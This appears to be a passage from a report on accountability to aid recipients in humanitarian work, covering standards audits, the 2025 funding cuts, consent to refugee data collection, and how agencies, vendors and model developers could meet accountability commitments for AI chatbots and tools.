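CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2022* averaged the scores that 95 organisations received in assessments against the Core Humanitarian Standard from 2015 to 2021. On a scale from 0 to 4, they scored highest on coordinating with others, at 2.8, and lowest on handling complaints, at 1.94.

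There is evidence that agencies improve when they are audited. The *HQAI & CHS Alliance Impact Study* (2024) analysed 89 reports from HQAI's audits of 43 organisations, along with self-assessments by 104 others. Scores rose from one audit to the next, and among organisations with a full certificate they rose most on complaints. An organisation's size and budget made no significant difference. But the study didn't compare audited organisations with similar unaudited ones, and those that choose an audit are probably keener to improve than most. Higher scores also don't prove that recipients noticed any change.

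Organisations that assessed themselves reported higher scores than auditors gave other organisations at a first audit. HQAI and CHS Alliance have not established why. The two methods differ, but generous self-grading seems likely to be part of the cause.

CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 200 organisations and reaches a similar conclusion. Organisations that measure themselves repeatedly become more accountable, and they improve most in the hardest areas. However, the largest humanitarian organisations have still not had their work checked against the standard. Size seems to make little difference to the scores, which suggests that the standard suits large organisations as well as small ones.

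### The cuts of 2025

Humanitarian funding fell from $47.5 billion in 2022 to about $33.3 billion in 2025. *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026) reports a 20 percent drop in 2025 alone and attributes nearly nine-tenths of the lost funding to the United States and Germany. Aid reached 64 million fewer people than the year before, and up to 23 percent of humanitarian jobs disappeared, according to Federalna's *Humanitarni sistem pred jednim od najvećih slomova od Drugog svjetskog rata* (2026), a Bosnian news report on ALNAP's review.

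The UN responded with what it calls hyper-prioritisation, limiting its plans to people in the most acute need. Lilly and Pearson (2026), in *Hyper-Prioritisation No Longer Makes Sense. Here's Why*, describe how planners cut the number of people they aimed to reach from 189.5 million to about 114 million in June 2025. Lilly and Pearson write that trust in the process is "evaporating among humanitarians and even some donors".

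Community engagement and safeguarding, which covers protection from abuse by aid staff, were among the first things agencies cut as funding for each person they aimed to help fell from $178 in 2021 to $90 in 2025. These cuts are understandable because complaints lines don't provide food, but cutting one can waste more aid money than it saves. A line that costs $100,000 a year in a camp of 50,000 people would take $2 of each person's $90. It would pay for itself if it helped the agency redirect a little over 2 percent of its aid from people who didn't need it to people who did. Agencies also make more decisions about whom to drop after a funding cut, so they have more mistakes to find.

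### Why feedback changes so little

In 2022 the UN's relief chief visited Djibo, a town in Burkina Faso that armed groups had cut off. *Beyond perceptions* records that community leaders and displaced people asked him to reopen the road used to bring in food, help local residents as well as displaced people, and end the war. He could not order the road open or stop the fighting. Agencies often point out that what people want most is outside their power, and in Djibo this was largely true, although agencies could decide to help local residents too.

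Many decisions that agencies do control are fixed before anyone asks recipients what they need. For example, a donor may have approved a budget for blankets, and the agency may have bought them in bulk because that is cheaper. If people then say they need cooking pots, a field worker can only record the request. ALNAP's *From tick box to turning point* argues that accountability to affected people (AAP) has become a technical specialism when it should be part of how the whole system works. Global Geneva's opinion article *Accountability is about leadership not mechanisms* argues that help lines offer agencies an easy way out. An agency can count calls and publish the number without giving up control over any decisions.

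Agencies also answer mainly to donors. A donor can demand its money back if an agency cannot account for $50,000 worth of blankets, but the agency usually faces no consequences if nobody wanted them. CHS Alliance concludes that standards and reporting requirements have multiplied, but those who ignore their commitments still don't consistently face consequences.

Aid organisations do face a few consequences. They can lose their certificate for a serious breach of the standard, and in 2025 twelve donors required or formally requested its use. Denmark's foreign ministry makes independent quality assurance a condition of its strategic partnerships with Danish charities (*CHS External Recognition*, 2024). A donor that withholds money because a charity lacks this assurance is practising surrogate accountability. Aid organisations also share records of sexual misconduct, and CHS Alliance's *2025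 Annual Report* counts more than 222,000 checks on job applicants. Sharing these records makes it harder for an abuser to move to another charity, but it does not help Halima with her rations.

Feedback sometimes changes a programme. During the Ebola outbreak of 2018 to 2020 in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, Red Cross volunteers wrote down what people said about the response. Some families believed that burial teams were stealing organs or burying bags with no body inside. The Red Cross introduced transparent body bags so relatives could see the face of the person who had died.

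This change was cheap and within the organisation's power. The Red Cross also needed it, because families who distrusted the burial teams hid their dead or attacked the teams, and the disease spread. Halima has no such leverage, since the food distribution runs just as well without her. ALNAP's *Getting accountability right* refers to a small but growing body of evidence that effective AAP improves aid. That evidence may persuade agencies whose work is threatened by recipients' distrust, but it won't help much with agencies that can succeed by their own measures while ignoring recipients.

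### Consent when food depends on it

Bidi Bidi, in north-western Uganda, opened in 2016 for people fleeing South Sudan and soon became one of the largest refugee settlements in the world. In early 2018, Ugandan officials faced accusations of inflating refugee numbers and misusing aid. The government and UNHCR then recounted refugees across the country, including in Bidi Bidi, and checked their fingerprints and irises. They verified about 1.1 million people, roughly three-quarters of the number they had expected.

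The count gave donors a more reliable figure. Biometric checks also benefit refugees, because they stop strangers from collecting a family's ration and make it harder for corrupt officials to invent families. But refugees had to hand over their fingerprints even though the scandal was mainly about officials, and a family that refused risked losing its food. CDAC Network's *Why we urgently need a humanitarian manifesto for AI* quotes Foni Joyce Vuni, a refugee researcher in Nairobi, describing the same condition at a London event in 2024: "If I don't give my data, I will not access services." She added that nobody answered to her for how they would use her data.

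Maubert, Kemp and Haykowska call this "transactional consent" in *Equipping communities for accountability in the age of artificial intelligence*. They interviewed 12 practitioners and held two workshops in early 2026 for CLEAR Global, an organisation that works on language and aid. They found that agencies routinely follow consent procedures but rarely give people an informed choice. Some languages have no direct equivalent for "data", and a hungry person is unlikely to ask how long the agency will keep her data. The practitioners were describing what aid recipients understand, not reporting their own understanding, so the study cannot establish how many recipients misunderstand.

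The best-known case involves the Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had fled mass killings by Myanmar's army. From 2018, Bangladesh and UNHCR jointly registered them and gave them a card they needed to get aid. Bangladesh then sent data on at least 830,000 of them to Myanmar, so that Myanmar could decide whom to let back.

For *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 of the refugees. Only one remembered staff asking whether they could share his data with Myanmar, and he said he had agreed because he didn't think he could refuse and still get the card. The refugees received a receipt with a box about this sharing, but it was in English, which only three of the 24 could read.

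UNHCR replied that staff had asked families separately and expressly for permission to share their data, and that anyone who refused still got the card. It also had a reason to share the data with Myanmar, since refugees who want to go home need Myanmar to accept that they came from there.

The interviews with 24 people cannot show how common the misunderstanding was among 830,000. But both accounts could be accurate. Staff may have put the question as UNHCR described, while frightened refugees in the queue understood it as another condition for getting the card. UNHCR could have reduced this risk by giving out the cards first and asking about Myanmar weeks later, with a spoken explanation in Rohingya. Refugees had gone on strike in November 2018, partly over fears that their data would reach Myanmar, so UNHCR had warning. Refugees who object later can't get their data back from Myanmar.

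Where people can't realistically refuse, a strict limit on what an agency may do with their data protects them better than signed consent. For example, an agency could require a fingerprint to collect food but bar itself from using the fingerprint for anything else. Similarly, a refugee who asks a chatbot because she needs to find the clinic will agree to almost any terms, so her consent matters less than whether the agency and its suppliers may keep her questions or train a model on them.

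### Who could keep each promise about an AI system?

The Core Humanitarian Standard defines an organisation broadly enough to include private companies. An AI company that assists people in crisis could adopt it immediately and say it was working towards applying it, though a stronger claim would require outside verification. A company that only rents a model to an aid agency might argue that the agency is the one assisting people. That argument is weaker when refugees use the company's own chatbot directly.

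The table applies each commitment to an agency's chatbot for refugees. The vendor is the company that builds the chatbot, and the developer is the company that trained the language model it uses.

| Commitment | What it would mean | Who could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Participation | Refugees help decide whether to use the chatbot and what it may do | The agency. Only the developer can give them a say over the model itself |
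| 2. Support that fits people's needs | Answers are correct for this camp and in its languages | The agency supplies local facts, the vendor keeps them current, the developer determines which languages work well |
| 3. Resilience | A local group could take over the service | The agency and the vendor, if the contract allows it |
| 4. No harm | Nobody gets dangerous advice or has their questions exposed | All three, and a failure by any of them is enough to cause harm |
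| 5. Complaints | People can report a bad answer and get it put right | The agency can receive reports. The cure may depend on the vendor or the developer |
| 6. Coordination | Five agencies don't run five chatbots that contradict each other | The agencies together |
| 7. Learning from feedback | Reports lead to changes, and people hear about them | The agency for its instructions, the vendor for the software, the developer for the model |
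| 8. Competent, respectful staff | Staff know the chatbot's limits and can take over | The agency. The developer has most influence on the chatbot's own manner |
| 9. Ethical use of resources | The chatbot is worth its cost, and someone has budgeted for upkeep | The agency and its donors |

The agency can meet the sixth and ninth commitments, and most of the third and eighth, without much help from the developer. It depends most on the developer for the fourth, fifth and seventh. Agencies already handle complaints worst, and complaints would become harder to handle because the organisation that receives a complaint may have no power to correct the fault.

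### Residents of Antakya judge a tool

Nesta has tried to let affected people judge an AI tool before an agency uses it. Its *How to manage AI risks* describes a proposed AI Safety Label, which would combine a technical review of a tool, a check on whether the agency can use it properly, and the community's views. Nesta has reported one community pilot so far. In November 2024, it took a Red Cross tool for finding damaged buildings in satellite images to Antakya, in southern Türkiye, where earthquakes had destroyed much of the city in 2023.

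A local facilitator held two workshops with 24 residents. Short animations explained how people assess earthquake damage now, how the tool works and where it goes wrong. For example, it might underestimate the damage in one district, which would then get less help. Residents discussed each point, questioned experts and voted. They chose staff training and continued monitoring of the tool's effects as the most urgent safeguards. Some pointed out that human inspectors have weaknesses too, because many of the inspectors had just lived through the earthquake.

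About 22 of the 24 residents (92 percent) were positive about using the tool. Even if they had been a random sample, the true figure for the city could have been from 73 to 99 percent. Most of them also first learned about the tool from the organisers' own animations. The ranking of safeguards is more useful than the 92 percent, because the Red Cross can use it to decide what to do first.

The pilot shows that people without technical training can judge a specific tool. One participant, who had only been to primary school, said the workshop had made it possible to explain AI to others. But the pilot doesn't show that agencies would have to act on such judgments, and an agency could ignore the prototype label's recommendation on whether to use the tool. Nesta intends the label to be independent, but the technical evaluation came from the Red Cross, which had built the tool. Humanitarians told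 Nesta that their organisations would not sign up unless donors strongly endorsed the label or large agencies went first.

A label also suits this tool better than it would suit a chatbot, because a developer might replace the chatbot's model a few months after residents judged it, which would make the label out of date.

### What refugees in Kakuma contributed

CDAC Network and FilmAid Kenya had made a short film in Kakuma refugee camp by March 2024, before CDAC Network's pilot that December. In the film, people described what they would like AI to do for them. CDAC Network presented it as a first attempt to explore how to consult refugees on the uses and governance of AI.

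McElhinney writes in *Community-in-the-loop* that refugees in Kakuma later gave early guidance on SAFE AI, a set of tools and advice that the network is developing with the Alan Turing Institute and Humanitarian AI Advisory. She says their comments about trust and about who suffers when a system fails challenged the project's assumptions about neutrality and about who should carry the risks. She wants communities to influence a system's design and its red lines, and to know when AI affects a decision about them.

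McElhinney doesn't give an example of a rule that refugees wrote, changed or blocked, so their influence on SAFE AI is hard to judge. They did take part while it was being developed, which is earlier than most aid recipients are consulted. She also warns agencies against using AI to analyse old surveys and complaints instead of talking to people, which could let an agency claim to have heard from thousands of refugees without speaking to any of them that year.

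She thinks shrinking budgets make separate complaint systems for AI unrealistic, and wants agencies to build on the ones they have. But Maubert and colleagues found that existing hotlines and complaint boxes mainly handle practical problems such as late deliveries, and rarely deal with data or digital systems. Agencies could keep a single phone line if they trained its staff to recognise complaints about software and gave them a contact with the power to fix the problem.

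### A model that the agency rents

A clerk at the complaints desk who traces Halima's missing rations to the software may still be unable to correct her record. Maubert and colleagues found that local staff often cannot change the central database, and that copies of the data may sit with partner agencies or on commercial platforms outside the agency's control. They heard that a system had automatically excluded people in Ukraine from national support after they applied unsuccessfully for international aid, and that these people could neither appeal nor get their details removed.

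With a chatbot, the agency may not even be able to find the error. Suppose refugees complain that its chatbot keeps telling people to report smugglers' threats to the police, in a country where the police deport people who come forward. The agency can add an instruction about the police, block the topic or pass such questions to a human. If the chatbot still gives the advice in Farsi but not in English, the fault is probably in the model, and only someone who can retrain the model can fix it.

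The agency could report the problem to the developer, but it may be a very small customer and cannot require a reply. It could switch to another company's model, but that model may produce the same advice. It could retrain an open-weight model itself only if it had the engineers, which the Cameroon Red Cross lacked.

If the agency fixes its own chatbot, it can tell the people who complained exactly what it changed, as the standard requires, but it can't promise them that the model has changed too.
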